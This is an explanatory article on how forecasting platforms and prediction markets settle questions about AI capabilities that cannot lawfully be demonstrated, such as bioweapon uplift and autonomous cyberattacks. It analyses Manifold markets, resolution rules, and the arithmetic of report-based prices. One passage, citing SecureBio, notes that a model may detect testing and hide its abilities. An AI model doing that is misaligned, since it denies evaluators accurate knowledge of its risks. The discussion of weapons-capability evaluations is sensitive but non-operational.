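# Forecasting dangerous AI capabilities that no one may demonstrate: how such questions are settled

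## How forecasting questions are settled, and why some abilities cannot be shown

A forecasting question is about the future and comes with a written rule for deciding the answer. People assign probabilities to the possible answers, and once someone has applied the rule, anyone can compare the forecasts with the outcome. Platforms such as Metaculus collect these probabilities from volunteers, while prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi let people bet on the answers. Some questions are about AI abilities that would do great harm in the wrong hands, such as the ability to help an untrained person make a biological weapon or break into computer networks.

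Public results settle forecasts about elections and inflation. But nobody can lawfully or safely build a weapon to settle a forecast about dangerous AI capabilities, so the answer has to come from another source, such as a company's report, an expert's judgment, a test score, an experiment with something harmless, or a disaster.

### Forecasts, prices and scores

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 (or 0% and 100%) for how likely the forecaster thinks an event is. SmartOrg's *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021), a textbook on business decisions, treats the number as a statement of what somebody knows, not as a property of the event. A company president with long experience gives a new area a 20% chance of holding oil, an analyst who has just seen the seismic surveys gives it 60%, and a worker at the well who has just struck oil gives it 100%. On this view all three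 are right, given what each knows. The textbook also explains that numbers can reveal disagreements hidden by words. It reports that, when asked to translate words into percentages, one senior executive might take "unlikely" to mean 20 to 30% and another less than 5%, and neither had noticed the disagreement.

Markets produce a probability less directly. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, describe the basic contract, which pays a dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who thinks the event is 70% likely expects to profit by buying at any price under 70 cents. Trading moves the price until buyers and sellers balance, and people read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance. This reading assumes that traders care only about their average gain, not risk.

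Even with that assumption, a price only partly reveals what traders believe, as the economist Charles Manski showed in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*. If everyone stakes the same sum, the market balances when the share of traders who think the event is more likely than the price implies equals the price. At a price of 0.60, 60% of traders hold beliefs between 0.60 and 1, and the other 40% hold beliefs between 0 and 0.60. The average belief could therefore lie anywhere from 0.36 to 0.84, though the ends of that range are extreme cases. Wolfers and Zitzewitz responded in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006) that in a broad class of models the price is usually close to the average belief. For questions about dangerous abilities, this gap between price and belief is probably the smaller worry, because the wording of a question can create a much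 wider one.

Some markets use real money, and others, such as Manifold, use a play currency. Metaculus is not a market; its users enter probabilities and earn points. The evidence is mixed on whether real stakes produce better forecasts, as many economists expect. The psychologist Philip Tetlock led the Good Judgment Project, a team that won a forecasting tournament run by a research agency of the US intelligence services. The project could not pay anyone for accuracy, so its members competed for reputation. Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, cited a newspaper report that they nevertheless beat a prediction market of professional analysts with classified information by 25 or 30%. He conceded that the tournament never compared them with large, heavily traded markets. Real money does make people fight harder over a question's wording afterwards, and real-money exchanges also face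 legal limits on what they may list.

Where there is no price, a platform needs a scoring rule. The best-known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with YES counted as 1 and NO as 0:

Brier score = (forecast − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. A forecaster who says 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Saying 0.5 earns 0.25 either way. The errors are squared so that forecasters do best, on average, by stating what they believe. Someone who believes 0.7 and says 0.7 expects an average score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the same person says 0.9 instead, the expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25. One can prove with calculus that the expected score is always lowest when the stated probability equals the believed one. A single score is weak evidence of skill, though, since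 a 70% forecast and a 60% forecast can each look good or bad on one outcome. Telling them apart takes many settled questions, and a question that nobody can settle does not add to that number.

### From wording to settlement

The author of a forecasting question drafts its resolution criteria, the rules for what evidence makes the answer YES or NO, and usually names a resolution source, the person, body or document whose statement will decide the answer. Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* describe the later steps. Volunteer moderators review the draft. Forecasting begins on the open date, and from then on the platform strongly discourages changes to the text because people have already made forecasts based on the old wording. After the close date, nobody can update a forecast. Around the resolution date, an administrator looks at the evidence and declares the result.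 If the rules give no answer, the administrator annuls the question, so stakes are returned and forecasts are not scored.

Under the guidelines, authors should also name a fallback in case the chosen source stops publishing, and prefer figures that a reliable public body issues regularly. Metaculus usually rejects questions that would take its staff more than about fifteen minutes to resolve. These rules are sensible, but they favour questions that a document can answer. An author who wants to know about an AI's weapons skill will be tempted to ask instead what a company will publish.

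The standard check on a draft question is the clairvoyance test. A question passes if someone who could see the whole future, but had no expertise or powers of analysis, could answer it without asking what it means. SmartOrg's example of a failure is "What will production costs be in 2010?", which doesn't specify today's dollars or 2010 dollars, or whether to include depreciation. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from the software company FutureSearch, gives a more recent example, "Will Waymo expand to London?" The robotaxi firm's expansion could mean a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and those could come months apart. One of the failures Metaculus lists is about AI, and concerns whether a system will "exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators". The usual remedy is to break the vague question into several narrow ones.

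Questions about forbidden abilities can fail this test even when their terms are well defined. One example is "Could this AI system enable a person without laboratory training to make a dangerous virus?" Even if the question's author has defined the person, the virus, the budget and the time allowed, the clairvoyant can search every future newspaper and laboratory notebook and find no answer, because nobody runs the experiment in any acceptable future. The question is about what would happen if someone tried, so seeing the whole future helps only if someone does try.

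### What stands in the way of a demonstration

The Biological Weapons Convention came into force on 26 March 1975. States that join it undertake never to develop, produce, stockpile, acquire or retain biological weapons, according to UNODA's summary, *Biological Weapons Convention*. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only their use. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, sets out the same prohibitions for chemical weapons. These treaties bind governments, and national criminal laws extend the prohibitions to companies and individuals. There is no exception for someone who makes a weapon to demonstrate what an AI system can do.

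Computer attacks can be demonstrated far more freely than dangerous abilities in biology. Laws such as the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and the UK's Computer Misuse Act punish access without permission, so a tester may attack a network whose owner has agreed, or a simulated one. But testers cannot demonstrate attacks on the targets people worry about most, such as working power grids, because the owners will not agree.

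Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025), in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity*, argue that testing an AI model for weapons knowledge may break American law even if no one handles a pathogen. Export rules cover certain technical information about pathogens and toxins, and showing such information to a foreign national counts as an export to that person's country, even if both people are in the United States. Many of the leading specialists are foreign nationals, and a licence can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their tests in weeks. The rules also forbid Americans to assist in the design of biological weapons anywhere in the world, and the three lawyers worry that a tester who gets a model to produce dangerous steps might fall under that ban. They think the law should not work this way, but no official guidance ruled it out when they wrote. In October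 2025, OpenAI asked the White House for a general authorisation to run such tests.

These rules matter to forecasters because they cover evidence about the weapon as well as the weapon itself. They largely exclude information that is already public but generally cover a company's confidential test results, so the most informative result may be one the company cannot freely share.

Developers also forbid customers to seek help with weapons, train their models to refuse, and hold back details that could serve as instructions. *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*, from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that builds such tests, explains that the closer a test comes to the real threat, the stronger the case for keeping it private, and that a private test gets little outside scrutiny. The concern is information hazards, meaning true information that does harm once it is released.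 Metaculus applies the same caution to its forecasting questions, citing instructions for building a bioweapon as an extreme example of such a hazard. It also steers question writers away from questions that could reward someone for doing harm.

Some abilities are also too dangerous to demonstrate. To show that a novice could make a pandemic virus, a trial would have to let one do it. A post on Planned Obsolescence, a blog on AI risk edited by Ajeya Cotra, described the most convincing experiment its author could think of. Each of a group of non-experts would get $50,000, three months and a secure laboratory fitted out like a garage, and would try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish. Half would use an AI mentor and the other half only the internet. The post acknowledged that even this trial might be impractical or unethical, and it left open whether a 5% success rate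 would be alarming enough to act on.

### Ability, report and event

A question in this area can be about the ability itself, a report of it, or a harmful event in which someone uses it. These three kinds of question are easy to confuse, but the rules for settling them differ greatly.

SecureBio ranks evidence that a model has a dangerous ability from weakest to strongest: theoretical argument, tests run on a computer, laboratory trials that measure uplift (how much better people do with the AI than without it), and real incidents. Everything below an incident is a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what nobody can test, and neither passing nor failing a proxy test conclusively settles whether the model has the ability. Planned Obsolescence notes that a model that fails is probably safe, but one that passes may still be harmless, because a written exam is very different from laboratory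 work. SecureBio is less sure that failure indicates safety, because test scores usually understate what a determined user could get out of a model, and a model may detect that it is being tested and hide what it can do.

Even an attack would be imperfect evidence that AI has a dangerous ability. SecureBio guesses that the first attackers to use AI will probably be people who could almost have managed without it, so investigators would have to show that the AI made the difference. The inquiries into the American anthrax letters and the Aum Shinrikyo cult took years. Whether an attack happens also depends on how many people want to commit mass murder and on their luck, so a low probability of an attack by 2030 is consistent with a high probability that the ability exists today.

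The remaining option is a report, which has a date and an author. An administrator can check it in fifteen minutes, and the clairvoyant can read it. Its weakness is that the only body that knows the answer may have a reason to keep quiet. Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting*, written for the research group Rethink Priorities, describes a case from outside AI. The betting exchange TradeSports offered a contract on whether North Korea would launch a missile that left its airspace by a certain date, and the rules named the US Department of Defense as the source of confirmation. The launch took place, but the department declined to comment on the airspace detail, which it treated as an intelligence matter, and TradeSports settled the contract as NO. Gil calls such a question misaligned because its wording is clear but doesn't match what people wanted to know. He does not think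 the drafting was foolish, since the department's statements normally track launches quite well. An AI company holding an alarming test result may have a similar reason to keep quiet.

Forecasters make a related mistake when they answer a different question from the one written. Tetlock recalls a tournament question on whether French or Swiss medical teams would find polonium in the remains of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat. Some people with strong views read it as "Did Israel kill Arafat?" and answered no. The best forecasters kept to the question as written, saw several ways polonium could have got there, and gave higher probabilities. The investigators did report evidence of polonium.

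### What a market on a report is pricing

The gap between an ability and a report of it can be put in one line of arithmetic. A report can appear because the ability is real and the developer announces it, or because the developer makes the announcement although the ability is not there. Adding the two routes gives:

P(YES) = P(ability) × P(report if able) + P(no ability) × P(report if not able)

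Suppose traders think it 60% likely that a model has the ability. If the model has it, they see a 50% chance that the developer will report it before the deadline in words that satisfy the criteria. If the model lacks it, they see a 10% chance of such a report. The probability that the question resolves YES is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.34. A newspaper that quotes the market as giving "a 34% chance that AI can help make bioweapons" understates the traders' estimate by 26 points, even though every trader has been perfectly rational.

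The price of this contract always lies between the two reporting chances, here 0.1 and 0.5, so traders who were certain the ability existed would still pay only 50 cents. A reader also can't work out the traders' belief from the price alone. If the developer had a 90% chance of reporting a real ability, a price of 34 cents would correspond to a 30% belief instead of a 60% one. When the two reporting chances are equal, the price carries no information about the ability.

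Secrecy, legal advice, fear of spreading dangerous details and slow publication schedules all lower the chance that a real ability is reported in time, which lowers the price. Caution mainly raises the chance that an ability is reported without proof. When Anthropic, another large AI developer, released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it activated protections meant for models that can significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes the company as calling the step "precautionary and provisional", since it could no longer clearly rule the danger out. A question about whether Anthropic would activate those protections would have resolved YES, even though the ability was still unproven. A cautious developer is also more likely to report a real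 ability, so caution raises both chances.

The figures in this table are invented. It assumes a 60% chance that the model has the ability and varies only the developer's habits. The last two columns give the probability that a careful reader should assign to the ability once the question has settled.

| Developer | Report if able | Report if not able | Price | Ability, after YES | Ability, after NO |
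|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.34 | 88% | 45% |
| Silent | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 75% | 57% |
| Cautious | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.74 | 73% | 23% |

A NO resolution gives almost no reassurance when the developer is silent, because it lowers the reader's estimate only from 60% to 57%. When the developer is cautious, the market price is 14 points above what traders actually believe, and a YES resolution raises that belief by only 13 points.

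The Brier score does not correct for this, because it is also calculated from the official result. In the original example, a forecaster who enters 0.60, the honest probability that the model has the ability, expects a score of about 0.29, while one who enters 0.34 expects about 0.22 (lower is better). To do well on such questions, a forecaster has to study the developer's publication habits at least as closely as the model.

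## Bioweapons markets settled by the judgement of their creator

Someone writing a forecasting question who doesn't want to depend on a company's wording can let a person decide the outcome instead. On Manifold, a play-money market, anyone can write a question, and its creator normally settles it by judging whatever evidence turns up. Three Manifold markets on AI's bioweapons ability are settled this way, and their creators gave traders very different amounts of guidance beforehand.

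### An end-to-end plan by the end of 2026

In 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that some steps in making a biological weapon require knowledge that nobody can find on Google or in textbooks. He said AI tools could already supply some of this knowledge, though incompletely and unreliably. He saw a substantial risk that in two or three years AI systems would "fill in all the missing pieces" and let many more people carry out large attacks.

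Manifold's *Will AI be able to provide an end-to-end plan for bioweapons production* turned this testimony into a bet with a deadline at the end of 2026. A company's internal experiment on an unreleased model would be enough for YES, but a high-level plan that lacked important low-level details would not.

The wording mixes several standards. The title is about a plan, the rules are about having enough knowledge to fill the gaps, and Amodei's warning was about people carrying out attacks. Someone could have a complete plan and still fail in the laboratory. The rules also require that Amodei's concern "be shown to be true", so the outcome depends partly on what somebody publishes, as well as on ability.

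A trader called AdamK doubted that laboratories would announce such an ability, and expected at most a vague sentence about a "concerning and extensive capacity" to help with bioweapons. The creator replied that such a sentence would be too vague for YES, but that they would lean towards YES if a laboratory announced that rigorous experiments had shown expert-level knowledge of how to commit bioterrorism. The creator thought this roughly matched OpenAI's "High" rating for CBRN risk and Anthropic's ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3, the tier of safeguards it later activated for Claude Opus 4), but wasn't sure that either company would make its ratings public.

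Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025, and OpenAI applied its High rating in biology that July. But Anthropic has repeated that its step was precautionary. It did not claim that a rigorous experiment had shown expert knowledge of bioterrorism, let alone a complete plan. The ratings therefore do not justify YES under the market's original text, though they arguably do under the creator's comment. However the creator resolves the market, some traders will be able to cite a written statement that supported their side.

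The price was 64% both in a copy of the page stored in April 2025 and in Manifold's copy of 30 October 2025, when the market was open. Both copies show 20 traders and a total volume of 7,800 units of play money. Stored copies can lag behind the live page, but if these are accurate, nobody traded on either company's rating.

Once the ratings were public, much of the remaining uncertainty was about the creator. Suppose traders see a probability q that the creator will accept the 2025 ratings as sufficient and, failing that, a 20% chance that stronger evidence arrives before the deadline. Then:

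P(YES) = q + (1 − q) × 0.2

A price of 0.64 gives q = 0.55. The 20% is invented, but on these numbers the price mostly reflects a near-even bet on how one person will interpret an old comment, rather than the chance that AI can plan a biological attack.

### Which "High" threshold comes first

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, gave traders far more detail. In December 2023 OpenAI published a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to rate how dangerous its models are, with "High" as the second-highest rating. In his Manifold market *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first*, Mowshowitz listed six abilities at that level and asked which one a language model from any company would reach first. The prices below come from a copy saved in April 2026.

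| Option, in shortened form | Price |
|---|---|
| Find and demonstrate valuable attacks on hardened computer targets without human intervention | 15% |
| Carry out an attack on a hardened target when given a detailed strategy | 4% |
| Enable a novel CBRN attack | 7% |
| Let an undergraduate with one introductory course create a known CBRN threat | 17% |
| Write content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent" | 19% |
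| Do open-ended machine-learning work that is a significant step towards self-improvement | 23% |
| None known by 1 January 2030 | 15% |

Self-improvement leads the list partly because Mowshowitz made the two CBRN abilities separate options. OpenAI's text, which a trader quoted in the comments, treats them as alternative ways of reaching a single threshold. Together they come to 24%, slightly more than self-improvement.

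Mowshowitz tied the market's definitions to the exact text OpenAI had online on 19 December 2023, whatever the company writes later. This was sensible, because OpenAI issued a second version of the framework on 15 April 2025. A separate Manifold market, *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level*, goes by OpenAI's own reports and uses the new definition of High for self-improvement. That definition compares the model's effect to giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable assistant. The 2023 definition concerns particular kinds of task on a working codebase, so a model could plausibly meet one definition but not the other.

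Freezing the definition at the 2023 text stops a company from moving the threshold, but it gives the judge more work. OpenAI no longer rates its models against that text, so Mowshowitz has to translate each new rating back into the old terms. The old terms were also loose. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, he welcomed the policy but called it very vague in several places, and wrote that it relied on people honouring its spirit.

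The market's creator will pick a winner once he is at least 90% confident that one of the conditions "has been met first". Unreleased systems count, as do models that would be High without their developer's safeguards. If one system reaches several thresholds together and the order is unclear, he will choose the threshold it exceeded most impressively. If nobody knows of any success by 1 January 2030, the "none known" option wins.

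A precautionary rating can't satisfy the 90% rule without other evidence. A company that cannot rule out an ability might think it 30% likely or 80% likely, and Mowshowitz would have to wait in either case. Someone who expects AI to advance quickly could therefore still buy the "none known" option if they think developers will keep their results secret or the evidence will stay unclear.

The rules also don't cover every case. Mowshowitz could become 95% sure that one company's model has reached the first cyber threshold and that another company's model has reached the self-improvement threshold, but only 70% sure that cyber came first. No option would then meet his 90% threshold for confidence. The tie-break applies only to a single system, and "none known" would be false.

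Something like this may already be happening. OpenAI's biology rating of July 2025 came first, but it was precautionary and used the newer definitions. The later evidence on cyber attacks is stronger. In 2026 Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had written working attacks on widely used operating systems, and that its researchers had built tools that let the model turn weaknesses into attacks without human intervention. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), also published by Anthropic, called this a "step-change" and described the model assembling complete attack chains.

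That is close to the wording of the first option in the table, though it is debatable whether the targets were "hardened" enough, and the claims come from the developer. Mowshowitz would also have to decide whether the biology threshold had already been met in 2025, because if it had, the better evidence on cyber attacks would make no difference. He had not settled the market in the April 2026 copy. The prices in that copy match those in Manifold's copy from July 2025, so they don't show how traders weighed any of this.

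### A plan or a product

The traders in Mowshowitz's market also disagreed about what it means to let a student "create" a weapon. One was sure that existing models, without their restrictions, could already advise on a chemical agent known since the First World War, and asked whether that would count. Presumably not, Mowshowitz answered. He would interpret the phrase as the company had meant it, and ask the company if he needed to. (He named Anthropic, though the text was OpenAI's, which was probably a slip.)

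A trader called nsokolsky then asked whether knowing the steps was enough. If so, the threshold was met in the 1970s, when John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton student, designed a nuclear bomb on paper. Another trader, jskf, assumed that the AI had to help someone who could not have managed without it. nsokolsky replied that the real hurdle is getting materials and equipment, and jskf suggested that the AI might then need to be good at advising on that too. Neither could find an answer in OpenAI's text, which refers to making threats accessible to people with basic training but does not specify whether a list of steps is enough or somebody has to make the weapon.

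One proposal in the thread was to have an expert build a novel weapon and then declare that it would have been impossible without the model. This would nearly prove the point, but the law forbids it. A written plan is much easier to obtain, but only a specialist can assess it, and even a specialist can't be certain it would work until someone tries. If the question requires only a plan, it can be settled but may be too easy to satisfy. Requiring an actual weapon is closer to what people fear, but nobody can test that directly.

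In 2024 OpenAI's own reasoning was closer to the product reading. A comment on Manifold's *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access* quotes the company on two of its o1 models. OpenAI rated them Medium because they could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. They did not enable non-experts, because making such a threat takes hands-on laboratory skills that the models could not replace. By that reasoning, a flawless written plan would not have earned a High rating unless it also made up for the missing skills. The title of the end-to-end plan market requires only a flawless plan, so the market's creator was probably wrong to treat its standard as roughly the same as OpenAI's.

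The question of who does the laboratory work came up again in Manifold's *Will an AI system design a pathogen*. A trader asked how an AI could do the "heavy lifting" when robots could not yet run the experiments, and the creator ruled that humans could run them under the AI's guidance. This makes a YES resolution considerably easier to reach, because skilled people can supply the experience that OpenAI thought its o1 models could not replace.

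### Carlini's question with dates attached

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, has long found confident claims about AI too vague to refute. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024), he gave readers about 30 questions to answer with probabilities or with ranges they were 90% sure of. One question was whether an AI system exists that can "meaningfully improve" the ability of non-experts to carry out sophisticated cyber attacks, develop biological or nuclear weapons, or otherwise cause severe harm.

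Manifold's *AI system exists that has significant CBRN risk* covers five dates. In a copy stored in June 2025, traders gave 57% for 1 January 2026, 75% for 2027, 83% for 2028, 85% for 2029 and 87% for 2030. These figures imply that, if the ability had not appeared by the start of 2026, it had a 42% chance of appearing during that year (18 points out of the remaining 43). The same calculation gives 32% for 2027 and only about 12% for 2028. It is hard to see why the chance should fall so suddenly. The simplest explanation is that the market had four traders and a total volume of 147 units of play money, so nobody had much reason to make the prices consistent.

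The title is also misleading because it mentions only CBRN risk, while the full question can also resolve YES for an AI that helps with cyber attacks.

Under the rules, the model must make a non-expert significantly better at the dangerous task, not just work as a somewhat better search engine. The evidence is to come from the developers' reports ("I will go by their reporting"), or from independent reports if the developers seem untrustworthy. The rules leave open who has to distrust the developers and which independent body would replace them. It is also unclear whether "I" is Carlini or whoever opened the market, so two people could reach different verdicts on the same sentence.

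For the earliest date, 1 January 2026, the evidence on biology conflicts. *AI and Biological Risk*, a post on the blog Forecasting AI Futures, summarises the developers' trials, in which models gave novices meaningful assistance but the results stayed below the levels the developers had set as signs of significant risk. That seems to support YES under the question's "meaningfully improve" but NO under the title's "significant CBRN risk". Independent evidence was less alarming. In the laboratory trial discussed in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, language models helped less than most forecasters had expected. The fallback to independent reports was presumably written with a company that plays down danger in mind, but here a judge who distrusted the companies would be pushed towards NO.

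The cyber half of the question is easier to answer for 1 January 2027. Anthropic reported that engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to look for serious weaknesses overnight and found a complete, working exploit in the morning. Engineers at an AI company are not typical non-experts, and an exploit is only part of an attack. Still, the rules defer to developers' reports and this one fits the question closely, so the natural reading is YES for January 2027 and every later date, even though the market's title is about bioweapons.

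Carlini does not appear to have published a ruling. In February 2025, he wrote in *AI forecasting retrospective* (Carlini, 2025) that it was too early to grade the answers. He looked instead at how confident people had been, and found that on a question about programming contests their ranges were so narrow that at most half could turn out right.

Carlini (2025) came closest to a verdict that November, in *Are large language models worth it?* He asked his audience to imagine a model, in the near future, whose knowledge let an untrained person with laboratory access start a pandemic. He was more definite about computer attacks, calling models "now quite good at exploiting vulnerabilities". When researchers published a test of known flaws in roughly a thousand programs, the best model had found about 13% of them. A newer model found 66% when it had thirty attempts. He added that causing harm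 takes more than finding a flaw. So in late 2025 he seems to have thought that the biology half was unproven and the cyber half was close. Six months later, he and Cheng were among the researchers who described the step-change in Mythos Preview.

Carlini may grade the predictions privately, since he offered to email participants each January from 2026 to 2030 about how theirs had held up. After writing the questions, he moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic in March 2025, as Willison noted in *Career Update*, so he now works for one of the companies whose reports would supply the answer. He discloses this and tells readers that he stands to gain financially if language models succeed.

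### Predicting the judge

The best argument for a human judge is that nobody can foresee what the evidence will look like. When Amodei testified, few people would have thought to write a rule for a company that activates its safeguards without having established the danger, but a judge can consider such a case when it arises. A judge can also dismiss a technicality, as Mowshowitz did with the old chemical agent. A judge could have paid out on the North Korean missile, which TradeSports settled as NO because the named source declined to comment. For abilities that nobody may demonstrate, the alternative to a judge is often a perfectly clear rule about the wrong thing.

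The drawback of settling a market by its creator's judgement is that traders have to forecast that person's opinion. Some creators make this explicit. One option in Manifold's *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* is "I will think that computer use has significantly improved since 2025", which traders put at 93%. Traders in the bioweapons markets are also forecasting the creator's opinion, although the titles sound factual.

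How well traders can predict a creator's ruling depends on how much the creator has written. Mowshowitz has published a great deal, some of it directly relevant to his market. He argued in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that a small team of testers cannot find everything a model can do, whereas the whole internet will after release, so testers have to assume that others will get more out of the model than they can demonstrate. A trader who had read this would expect him to accept evidence that stops short of a full demonstration. For the end-to-end plan market, traders have only one reply from the creator to study, and it is in tension with the market's own text.

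Rulings can also change a contract that people have already bought. Manifold adds dated, machine-written summaries of a creator's comments to the rules while trading continues. One market covered the predictions of the *AI 2027* scenario, including the claim that AIs can do everything taught by a computer science degree. According to one such update, the creator would interpret this claim as requiring a consensus that AI can fully replace a junior software engineer, which is a different and probably harder test. The updates save newcomers from searching the comments, but people who bought earlier now hold a bet on something different.

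Creators can limit their own discretion by relying on assessments from outside bodies. The background to Manifold's *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation* refers traders to public assessments from the UK AI Security Institute, the US National Academies and others. The creator still has to interpret these assessments, and has offered to change the criteria.

Finally, a market's creator may lose interest or leave the platform long before the market closes. Mowshowitz's runs to 2030, and the account that created the pathogen-design market already appears to be gone. If it is, whoever settles that question will have to rely on the creator's old replies about human helpers and how much of the work the AI must do.

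## Expert verification: named judges, councils and panels

Few people who create markets on biological weapons are biologists. A creator can make up for this by tying the answer to a study run by specialists and naming people to consult if the result is unclear. Manifold's *By the end of June 2025, will closed-source LLMs increase access to pandemic agents?* did both. Closed-source LLMs are large language models available only through their developers, and pandemic agents are viruses or other organisms that could cause a pandemic.

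The market's creator would compare any new study with two from early 2024, one by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and one by OpenAI. The market would resolve YES if a similar report found that people with a language model got "far easier access" to pandemic agents than people without one. Access meant a theoretical plan that experts in biology or virology thought workable, so nobody had to obtain an agent. The market would resolve NO if the report found little change from 2024, and the creator would annul it if no similar report appeared.

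### The two baseline studies

For RAND's *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) had small teams play malicious groups planning a biological attack. Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, describes 15 teams of three, each with one of four goals. All had internet access, and some also had one of two chatbots. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference between teams with and without a chatbot. They did not think any plan was likely to succeed.

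OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a test of 100 people working alone. Half were biology PhDs with laboratory experience, and half were students who had taken at least one university biology course. A random half of each group had GPT-4 as well as the internet, and the experts' version did not refuse dangerous questions. A specialist graded the written answers without knowing who had used the model. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and neither gain was statistically significant.

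These results are an unreliable baseline. OpenAI acknowledged that with 100 participants it could detect only very large effects. Walsh also reports a dispute over a statistical correction that made the significance test stricter. Without the correction, the results would have counted as significant, so the outcome of a market settled by this study could have depended on the choice of statistical method.

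RAND's result depended heavily on who took part. Partway through, the researchers saw that some teams were struggling to get past the chatbots' safety features, so they added a team with long experience of language models. Its average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. The researchers concluded that a team's make-up seemed to matter more than whether it had a chatbot. A later study could therefore get a different result by recruiting different people, even if the models had not improved.

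### What counts as a similar report

One trader suggested that OpenAI's tests of its o1 models might already justify YES. Experts had compared the models' answers to long questions about biological risk with answers written by other experts, and preferred o1-preview's answers for accuracy 72% of the time. But nobody in that test used a model to improve their own plan, and the market's rules refer to participants with and without a model. OpenAI had argued in the 2024 study that researchers need human participants to fully understand how a model changes access to information. By that standard, the o1 test was probably not similar enough.

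A second candidate appeared less than three weeks before the deadline. *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a RAND working paper, challenged claims that existing models posed minimal risk. It disputed the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn at the bench, citing among other examples a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. The paper argued from cases rather than comparing two groups of people, so the question's creator might accept it if "similar" meant similar in subject, but would not if it meant similar in method.

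The developers' own trials, including the one Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, are a closer match. Novices in those trials got meaningful but limited help, which is more than "little change" and perhaps less than "far easier access". The rules don't cover results in between or specify which report counts if two disagree.

If the answer was ambiguous, the creator would ask Jeff Kaufman and Jasper Goetting for second opinions and follow the majority. Each of the three could choose yes, no or annulment, so there might be no majority. The creator disclosed working for SecureBio, though not on its tests of language models. The rules contain no such disclosure about the two referees. Traders would want one even if they suspected no bias, because colleagues tend to read the same evidence and reach the same view, so a colleague's second opinion adds less information.

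A copy of the page saved before the deadline and the creator's ruling shows a price of 63%, with 10 traders and a total volume of 242 units of play money. On the public evidence, the developers' trials would have made annulment hard to defend, and the choice between YES and NO would have been close.

### How annulment distorts a price

The possibility of annulment affects the price, even though everybody would get their stake back, because traders can ignore any outcome in which they neither win nor lose.

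Take a model that traders think is 60% likely to have the dangerous ability. If it does, there is a 50% chance that a positive study appears before the deadline, and otherwise no study appears. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance of a negative study. Then:

P(YES) = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30

P(NO) = 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36

P(void) = 1 − 0.30 − 0.36 = 0.34

A trader who pays p for a contract gets one dollar after YES, nothing after NO and p back if the market is void. The fair price is the one at which the average payout equals the cost:

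p = 0.30 + 0.34p, so p = 0.30 / 0.66 = 0.45

The market price is 45% even though every trader believes the probability is 60%, because an alarming result is less likely to be published than a reassuring one. If both were equally likely to be published, the price would be 60%, however rare studies were. Counting silence as NO would lower the price further, to 30%. Annulling the market when no study appears therefore corrects for a general shortage of studies, but not for a shortage of alarming ones.

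The table varies these invented assumptions while keeping the 60% belief. The last row adds the problem of small studies, which have a 30% chance of missing a real ability and reporting little change.

| Assumption | YES | NO | Void | Price | Ability, if void |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Studies appear half the time either way | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 60% | 60% |
| Original example | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 45% | 88% |
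| Small studies can miss a real ability | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 36% | 75% |

In the original example, a market annulled for lack of a study is bad news, because a missing study usually means that the ability exists and nobody has reported it. A careful reader should therefore raise the estimated probability that it exists from 60% to 88%. But the platform does not score annulled forecasts, so its accuracy record leaves out the cases in which the lack of a study was most informative.

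The 63% price on the pandemic-agents question was likewise an estimate of how a decisive study would come out if one appeared. If alarming and reassuring studies appeared at the rates in the original example, that price would correspond to a 75% belief that the ability exists.

### Lists of approved bodies

A question writer can also rely on institutions instead of individuals. Manifold's *Will AI provide significant uplift to CBRN threat creation* resolves YES if, by the end of 2029, any of four sources explicitly states that AI "has materially lowered barriers" for non-experts. The four are the British and American government AI safety institutes, the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body) and the International AI Safety Report.

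The market has four other routes to YES:

- a peer-reviewed study with government involvement, or a test under a government contract, that demonstrates the effect in people with only a high-school education
- a study in a leading journal or conference with extensive evidence from at least two AI models, or one in a lesser venue that another team replicates within two years
- an attack or foiled attempt in which investigators or courts conclude that AI materially helped someone without a scientific education
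- new AI regulations or export controls that cite the risk from non-experts as a justification

A stored copy shows a price of 70%, with six traders and a total volume of 89 units.

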